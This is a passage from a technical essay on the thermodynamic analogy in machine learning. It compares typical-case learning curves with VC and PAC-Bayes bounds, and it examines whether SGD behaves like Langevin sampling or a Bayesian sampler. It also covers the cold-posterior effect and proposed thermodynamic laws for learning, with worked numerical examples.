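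The guarantee covers the student, a distilled copy of the teacher, and computing it requires running the whole training process. Picard-Weibel and colleagues raise a more basic objection to compression bounds in general. They argue that these bounds show compressibility is a good heuristic but don't explain why real data lead to compressible networks.

Researchers have also applied PAC-Bayes bounds to later stages of a language model's development. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bounds the effect of training a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The bound requires the change in the weights to be highly compressible. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers models that grade other models' answers. It uses a generalised form of Catoni's bound, which lets researchers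 choose the best β after seeing the data without loosening the bound.

### What the results assume

Typical-case calculations need more assumptions than either kind of bound.

| Assumption | Typical learning curve | VC bound | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known distribution of inputs | Yes | No | No |
| Independent examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large system | Usually | No | No |
| Target of a known, simple form | Usually | No | No |
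| New data from the training source | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The analogy assumes a known distribution of inputs, because the density of states depends on how often each hypothesis errs, which depends on the inputs. The ±1 perceptron jumps to perfect generalisation when its inputs point in random directions. If each input instead has a single nonzero component, chosen at random, each example reveals only the sign of one weight. The average error is then ½ exp(−α), where α is the number of examples per weight, and it falls smoothly to 14% at α = 1.25 and 0.3% at α = 5. With 1,000 weights, finding the teacher exactly takes about 6,900 examples, compared with 1,249 for inputs in random directions. The hypothesis class and its VC dimension are the same in both cases.

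**Independent examples.** Every bound above assumes that the examples are independent, in order to multiply probabilities or apply Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose that a dataset of 10,000 examples consists of 1,000 independent examples, each copied ten times. For one fixed rule and δ = 0.05, the formula √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with n = 10,000 allows the expected error to exceed the training error by 1.2 percentage points. The correct figure is 3.9 points, from n = 1,000. The examples need not be identically distributed. Catoni's bounds allow each one to come from a different source, and they then limit the average error over those sources. Successive words in a text are far from independent, so Qiu and colleagues use a separate version of the bound for the loss per token.

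The analogy assumes a large system, because its typical-case predictions rely on self-averaging. Meir and Merhav noted in 1995 that physicists usually took self-averaging for granted and that, to their knowledge, nobody had established it for learning. Barbier and colleagues later proved it for perceptrons and related models, but not for deep networks. The theory also assumes that the ratio of examples to parameters stays fixed as both grow. Training language models on 20 tokens per parameter keeps this ratio fixed, and a theory in which complexity grows with the number of parameters would then predict a constant code length per parameter. Qiu and colleagues found that code length per parameter falls as models grow, which suggests that the parameter count is the wrong scale for these models.

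Most exact results assume that the labels come from a teacher of the same form as the student. Meir and Merhav bounded the free energy from above by averaging the energy, and from below with the annealed approximation. The two bounds agree as n grows if the class contains the target. Otherwise they differ, and for classes of finite VC dimension the upper bound is the correct one. For example, if the best hypothesis in the class has an error rate of 10% and β = 2.2, the upper bound is 0.22 per example and the annealed approximation gives 0.09, even with unlimited data. The VC bound still applies when the target is arbitrary, but only in its slower √(d/n) form.

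Typical curves, VC bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds all assume that new data come from the same source as the training set, and all fail if the source changes after training. In the noiseless threshold problem, the four examples leave the 22 thresholds from 34 to 55, and the true one is 40. For numbers drawn evenly from 1 to 100, a threshold picked at random from the 22 has an average error of 6.4%. If the new numbers come only from 34 to 54, the average error is 31%. The learner and its training set are the same, but the new source produces only numbers on which the remaining thresholds disagree.

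If the new source only changes how often familiar inputs occur, and no input becomes more than k times as common, the error grows by a factor of at most k, which here is 100/21, or about 4.8. This bound doesn't cover inputs that the training source never produces. In the earlier example where no training input lies between 0.4 and 0.5, the learner's error on the training source falls as 1/n². If the true threshold is 0.45, its average error on inputs from inside the gap stays at about 25%, however many examples it sees.

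## Do real training runs fit the picture of thermal equilibrium?

The Gibbs distribution describes a learner that picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to the hypothesis's Boltzmann weight. Almost nobody trains a network that way. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples, moves the network's weights slightly downhill, and repeats. Whether the result resembles a draw from a Gibbs distribution depends largely on the noise in those estimates.

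### Langevin dynamics and gradient noise

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with exactly the kind of noise that leads to a Gibbs distribution. It takes its name from Paul Langevin, who in 1908 described how the molecules of a liquid knock a suspended particle about. For a network with weights w, learning rate η and temperature T, each step is

w ← w − η∇L(w) + √(2ηT) ξ,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and ξ is a fresh random draw from a standard bell curve for each weight.

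Let p(w) be the density at w of a very large number of such runs, each with a single weight. The downhill steps carry runs towards the minimum at a rate p(w)L′(w), and the noise spreads them from crowded places to less crowded ones at a rate −Tp′(w). The two flows cancel when p′/p = −L′/T, so p is proportional to exp(−L/T). Once the runs have this density, it stops changing, so this Gibbs distribution is the equilibrium. If L is the total log loss minus the logarithm of the prior, and T is 1, it is the Bayesian posterior.

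SGD is noisy even without added noise, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that if this noise were equally strong at every point in parameter space and in every direction, SGD would be Langevin dynamics, with a temperature proportional to the scale of the noise.

A model with two weights shows the effect of noise that is stronger in some directions. It predicts a number from two independent inputs with mean squares 1 and 0.01, and the labels have noise of variance 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the curvature is 1 along the first weight and 0.01 along the second. Near the best fit, the variance of the gradient noise along each weight is proportional to the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of ten examples, SGD settles into the spread shown here, next to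 a Gibbs distribution with the same total loss.

| Curvature | Variance of the weight, SGD | Variance of the weight, Gibbs | Excess loss, SGD | Excess loss, Gibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0013 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.000025 | 0.0013 |

Under the Gibbs distribution, the steep and flat directions have the same excess loss, as equipartition requires. Under SGD, the steep direction has 100 times as much as the flat one, so its effective temperature is 100 times higher.

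*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) proposes tuning a constant learning rate so that the spread of the weights approximates the posterior. In the two-weight model with 1,000 examples, the posterior variance is about 0.001 for the steep weight and 0.1 for the flat one. A learning rate of 0.02 gives the steep weight the right spread, but the flat weight would need a learning rate of 2, at which the steep weight no longer settles. Matching both requires a separate learning rate for each weight.

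The noise also depends on position, and it disappears at a point that fits every example perfectly, because every example's gradient is zero there and the batches no longer differ. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* with a point that moves on a sphere. Each training example is a great circle, and its loss is the squared distance from the point to the plane of that circle. Two great circles always cross, so some point fits both examples perfectly, but three generally have no common point. When the team trained on one example at a time, the point kept jittering around the minimum with three examples. With two, it converged until the loss was 10⁻¹⁶, where they stopped the run.

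This is a problem for some thermal explanations of grokking. *Generalization in Learning* (Kozyrev, Lopatin and Pechen, 2026) models SGD as Langevin dynamics at a fixed temperature. It uses the Eyring formula from chemistry, in which the rate of escape from a valley is proportional to exp(−β(F₁ − F₀)), where F₀ is the free energy of the valley and F₁ is the free energy of the pass leading out of it. Wide valleys have more entropy and so a lower F₀, which makes them harder to leave. This would explain why noisy training tends to end in wide minima.

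Their account of grokking starts from an experiment in which a network memorised its examples in about 1,000 steps and generalised after about a million. While the network memorises, they argue, the loss pulls the weights steadily, so the distance travelled grows in proportion to the number of steps. Once the training loss is zero, only noise moves the weights, and the distance grows as the square root of the number of steps. Travelling a similar distance then takes about the square of the original number of steps, or about a million instead of a thousand.

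The agreement depends on the learning rate. At the same temperature, a learning rate ten times smaller would make both phases ten times longer, 10,000 and 10 million steps, and 10 million is not the square of 10,000. The explanation also needs noise in the region of zero loss, where batch noise disappears. Their account of the effect of data is more promising. If each new example removes a fixed fraction of the zero-loss region, the region's entropy falls linearly with the number of examples and, by the Eyring formula, the time to generalise falls exponentially. The original experiment had found such a fall, but Kozyrev and colleagues did not test the argument on new data.

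Real runs also end before they reach a steady state. Practitioners usually lower the learning rate during training, which resembles rapid cooling, and stop when the error is low enough. The final weights may therefore depend on the initial weights.

### Which functions does training find?

Exhaustive learning assumes that training picks at random among the networks that fit the examples. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested this by training the same network up to a million times.

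In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Each run began with new random weights, used the same 10,000 training images, and stopped after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. They then recorded how the network labelled 100 test images. They treated two networks as the same function if all 100 labels agreed, which allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different functions.

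For comparison, they drew a million functions from a Bayesian posterior. They could not sample the network's own posterior directly, so they used a Gaussian process, which the network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide.

| Measurement | SGD | Bayesian sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Average test error | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Probability held by the 913 functions that both methods found | 97.70% | 99.96% |

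A few dozen functions held 90% of the probability in both cases. For most of the common functions, the two probabilities differed by less than a factor of ten, so both methods are extremely selective in the same way. Only about one in 10²⁵ possible labellings has three errors or fewer, and nearly all the runs found one of these.

The match between SGD and the posterior across hundreds of functions is weaker evidence than it seems. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so 100 separate error rates, one per image, roughly determine the probability of a function. Any two methods that tend to misclassify the same few images would therefore assign similar probabilities to all 913 functions. The agreement still shows that SGD and the posterior tend to misclassify the same images.

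Bayesian sampling described SGD better than the neural tangent kernel did. The kernel is a noise-free theory of gradient descent with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. Its average error was 1.69%, but the functions found with it accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability.

The correlation also appeared with other optimisers, with convolutional networks on photographs of clothing, and with a recurrent network that classified film reviews. On 301 radar measurements, the optimiser Adam had an error of 4.59%, against 5.41% for the Gaussian process. Changing the batch size altered the probabilities slightly, and changing the learning rate could undo the effect.

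Mingard and colleagues conclude that the bias towards good functions comes mainly from the network's architecture and only secondarily from SGD. This fits the view that Joar Skalse, a co-author, took in his criticism of singular learning theory. But the two-class tasks were easy, and 100 test images cannot distinguish functions that differ only on rarer inputs. Because the study used a Gaussian process, it is also unclear how closely SGD matches the posterior of a finite-width network.

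### Why cold posteriors can predict better

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the weights of finite networks with Langevin dynamics at different temperatures T, raising the whole posterior, including the prior, to the power 1/T. If the prior and the likelihood are right, T = 1 gives the best predictions on average.

Wenzel and colleagues trained a network to classify small photographs, using 50,000 examples, and averaged the predictions of 27 sets of weights from a run of 1,500 passes through the data. At T = 1 the average was worse than one network trained with SGD. Below T = 0.1 it was much better, and even at T = 0.0001 it beat SGD. That temperature is equivalent to counting each photograph 10,000 times, which makes a dataset of 500 million. For a network that judged film reviews, the best temperatures were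 between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues call the improvement at temperatures below 1 the cold-posterior effect.

They first looked for the cause in the sampler. On small networks with artificial data drawn from the model itself, their sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method that corrects its own errors, and T = 1 was best for both. On the photographs, T below 1 was best at every batch size from 32 to 256. Sampling errors were therefore an unlikely cause, so they turned to the prior, which assumed that each weight came from a standard normal distribution. A typical network drawn from this prior assigned almost all the photographs to the same few classes, which is implausible as a prior belief. But making the distribution wider or narrower did not remove the effect.

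*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reached a different conclusion after running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same kinds of network. At T = 1, the Bayesian average beat both SGD and ensembles of separately trained networks. The cold-posterior effect disappeared without data augmentation, the practice of training on flipped and shifted copies of each photograph. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* reports that removing augmentation nearly eliminates the effect in all of Wenzel and colleagues' examples.

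A flipped copy of a photograph adds some information, but the usual loss still counts one example per photograph, so some extra weight on the data is reasonable. One earlier group had used a temperature of 1/5 for roughly this reason. A factor of 10,000 is harder to justify this way, and *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) cites work in which the cold posterior effect persisted after a proper Bayesian treatment of augmentation.

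Another proposed cause is data curation. Dataset curators often drop ambiguous images, which makes the remaining labels more reliable than the likelihood assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that this explains only part of the effect, and that its exact conditions have been hard to determine.

Cheng and colleagues trained without data augmentation on three image datasets. They compared seven approximate Bayesian inference methods under four families of prior, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The size of the effect depended heavily on the method and little on the prior. It was strong for mean-field methods, which treat the weights as independent. It was mixed for a method that fits a bell curve around one trained network, and weaker for methods that train several networks and push them apart.

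The mean-field approximation can produce a cold-posterior effect. Suppose a prediction depends on the sum of two weights, and the data determine the sum well but the difference poorly. Let the posterior precision, the inverse of the variance, be 100 along the direction of the sum and 1 along that of the difference. The true variance of the sum is 0.02. The mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of 2/101, so the sum has a variance of about 0.04, twice the correct value. Setting T = 0.5 halves this variance and almost exactly corrects the prediction. When the prediction depends on the sum of 100 weights, the approximation can overestimate the variance by a factor approaching 100, and the best temperature is then about 0.01.

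In this example, the approximation also greatly understates the uncertainty in each weight, giving a variance of 0.02 instead of 0.5. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found the same combination of too much uncertainty in the predictions and too little in the weights, and suggest it as a possible explanation for their results.

Colder posteriors also help outside classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) compared five temperatures in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, and found that lower temperatures gave higher scores on simple video games.

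A cold posterior is still a Boltzmann distribution, so this doesn't contradict the identity between Bayesian posteriors and Boltzmann distributions. But it weakens the claim that n examples set the inverse temperature at which a network should operate. That claim is right only if the likelihood correctly describes how much information each example gives the learner. If the likelihood is wrong or the sampler is crude, the network can predict better at another temperature.

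### Does SGD minimise a free energy?

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues asked whether SGD with a fixed learning rate minimises a free energy U − TS, as a physical system at a fixed temperature does. Here U is the average training loss and S is the entropy of the distribution of weights.

They trained convolutional networks on small photographs for 1.6 million steps with batches of 128. They kept the length of the weight vector fixed, because in many networks the length changes the effective step size. At each learning rate they waited for the loss to level off, then estimated the entropy from the distances between 1,000 successive weight vectors. They used the general definition of temperature in physics, dU/dS, which here is the change in loss per unit of entropy between one learning rate and the next.

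For a network too small to fit all its training examples, the temperature rose steadily with the learning rate. A larger network behaved similarly at learning rates between about 0.001 and 0.01. At lower rates its loss and entropy kept falling, and the temperature approached zero. This matches the point on the sphere, where noise disappears when some setting fits every example. But in the larger network, the gradients of individual batches shrank more slowly than the average gradient, roughly as its 0.78th power. With fewer training images, the exponent rose towards 1, the value for a network that can fit every example.

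The measured temperature is informative about the run, but the test of free-energy minimisation is weak. For each learning rate, Sadrtdinov and colleagues chose T to make U − TS lowest at that learning rate, comparing it only with the distributions that SGD produced at other learning rates. Such a T exists whenever the curve of loss U against entropy S bends upward.

The two-weight model passes this test even though its resting state is far from a Gibbs distribution. Changing the learning rate changes both weights' variances together, so the loss grows exponentially with entropy. The measured temperature is 0.0025, the average of 0.005 for the steep direction and 0.00005 for the flat one, and it rises with the learning rate. But the Gibbs distribution in the table has the same average loss as SGD and 1.6 more entropy, so its free energy is lower. SGD therefore does not minimise the free energy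 in this model, which the test cannot detect.

Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, add pressure and volume to the thermodynamic analogy. They study networks with normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals so that multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. This makes the gradient perpendicular to the weight vector, so every gradient step lengthens the vector. Weight decay, a standard method that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, shortens it.

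Let r be the length of the vector, d the number of weights, λ the strength of weight decay (here unrelated to the learning coefficient), and σ² the noise per direction at length 1. For small steps, each one adds about η²σ²(d − 1)/r² to r² and weight decay removes 2ηλr². The two balance when

r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/(2λ).

If weight decay is the pressure p, r²/2 is the volume V, and ησ²/(2r²) is the temperature T, the equation for r becomes the ideal gas law, pV = RT, with R = (d − 1)/2. The gas law is that equation in different notation, so it adds no prediction about training.

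Sadrtdinov and colleagues also tested a Maxwell relation, one of the identities that link the entropy of a gas to its volume, pressure and temperature. In their setting, the relation requires the slope of the entropy with respect to ln η to exceed its slope with respect to ln λ by (d − 1)/2. They trained an image classifier with 43,692 weights for a million steps at many combinations of η and λ. After they smoothed the noisy entropy estimates, the two sides of the relation agreed within about 3%.

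The relation follows without the thermodynamic view, although they regard this result as strong evidence for that view. The total entropy is the entropy of the vector's direction plus (d − 1) ln r. In the resting state, the distribution of directions depends on η and λ only through their product, so its entropy changes equally with ln η and ln λ and cancels from the difference. The length is proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4), so the difference is (d − 1)/4 + (d − 1)/4 = (d − 1)/2. This holds for any kind of gradient noise, so the experiment supports the formula for r and the entropy estimates but does not show that training reaches a Gibbs distribution.

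Sadrtdinov and colleagues acknowledge that, for real networks, the energy in their theory is an unknown function of both the loss and the noise. They can't calculate it, so they can't check directly that training minimises the corresponding free energy. They also found that σ² changes with the settings, and that at strong weight decay the temperature sometimes fell as the learning rate rose.

### Laws without a counterpart in learning

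In physics, when two bodies are in contact, heat flows from the hotter to the colder until both reach a temperature in between. Two Bayesian learners with 1,000 and 10,000 examples have nothing to exchange until they share data. Both then have 11,000 examples, and so a lower temperature than either had before.

Energy is conserved under the first law of thermodynamics, but training loss is not. When a network's loss falls from 2 to 1, nothing else gains the missing unit. The physical derivation of the Boltzmann distribution assumes that a system and a heat bath share a fixed total energy, whereas the learner's version comes from multiplying the probabilities of independent examples. The learner's temperature, 1/n, changes only when someone adds or removes data.

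Under the second law, the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. When water freezes, its own entropy falls, but the heat it releases raises the entropy of the surroundings by more. A learner's entropy also tends to fall as examples arrive, but no surroundings gain entropy in return. One consequence of the second law does carry over to learning. If the training set and temperature are fixed and the training rule leaves the Gibbs distribution unchanged, the free energy of a collection of runs never rises. Langevin dynamics leaves this distribution unchanged, but SGD generally does not.

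Balsubramani (2025), in *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families*, tries to derive all the laws for a broad class of probability models. An exponential family gives a data point x a probability proportional to exp(Σ λᵢfᵢ(x)), where the fᵢ are measured features and the λᵢ are parameters, again unrelated to weight decay. Bell curves and biased coins are examples. The states here are data points instead of hypotheses, and each feature has its own temperature, 1/λᵢ.

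This version of the first law splits a change in loss into work, which better training could remove, and heat, which no model could avoid. For example, suppose a model has learned that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the rate then shifts to 60%. The model's loss rises from 0.611 to 0.696 per toss. Of this increase, 0.062 is heat, because a 60% coin is harder to predict, and 0.023 is work, because the model still predicts 70%.

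Statisticians already make this split when they write the log loss as an entropy plus a Kullback-Leibler divergence. The law is a correct accounting identity, but it does not make the loss a conserved quantity, and the paper tests no new prediction. The heat capacity and equipartition results are also known properties of these models, renamed in the terms of physics. Balsubramani does define one quantity, housekeeping heat, that he says standard statistical analysis lacks. It measures changes in the observed averages that changes in the data points do not account for. It might be useful for studying shifts in the data, but he does not apply it to any.

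One of his forms of the second law is wrong as written. In this form, changing a model raises its free energy by at most the average change in energy, averaged over the prior. But if the prior is a fair coin and the model switches from 70% heads to 50%, the free energy rises by 0.51 while the average change in energy is 0.42. The inequality holds if the average is over the starting model's distribution, which gives 0.59, and the paper also includes that version.

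Okanohara (2026), in *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I*, studies the path of training rather than its end point. He follows a large collection of Langevin runs at a fixed temperature and shows that the free energy falls at a rate equal to the mean squared speed of the flow of probability. He calls the total fall in free energy "entropy production". In a physical system, dividing this quantity by the temperature would give the entropy gained by the system and its heat bath together. Okanohara notes that his quantity is a transport cost for probability, not heat exchanged with a bath.

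His main result is a speed limit. If training lasts for a time τ, the free energy must fall by at least W²/τ, where W is the Wasserstein distance between the starting and final distributions of weights. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance the runs can move to get from one distribution to the other. If W is 10, the free energy must fall by at least 10 when τ is 10, and by at least 1 when τ is 100.

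A training run could violate this inequality if the model were wrong, so it is more than a renaming. At zero temperature it reduces to a familiar limit on gradient descent, in which the squared distance the weights move is at most the training time multiplied by the fall in loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, 10,000 small steps take a time of 1,000, so if the loss falls by 2, the weights cannot have moved further than √(1,000 × 2), or about 45. Okanohara extends this limit to noisy training, using results that physicists and mathematicians had already proved for diffusing particles. He reports no experiments, and the link to free energy assumes constant noise and a fixed learning rate.

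The bound is too indirect to support Okanohara's suggestion that it constrains how quickly any system can become more intelligent. It measures distance between weights, which is a poor measure of learning. Swapping the weights of two hidden neurons may move a network a long way through weight space, but its predictions stay exactly the same.
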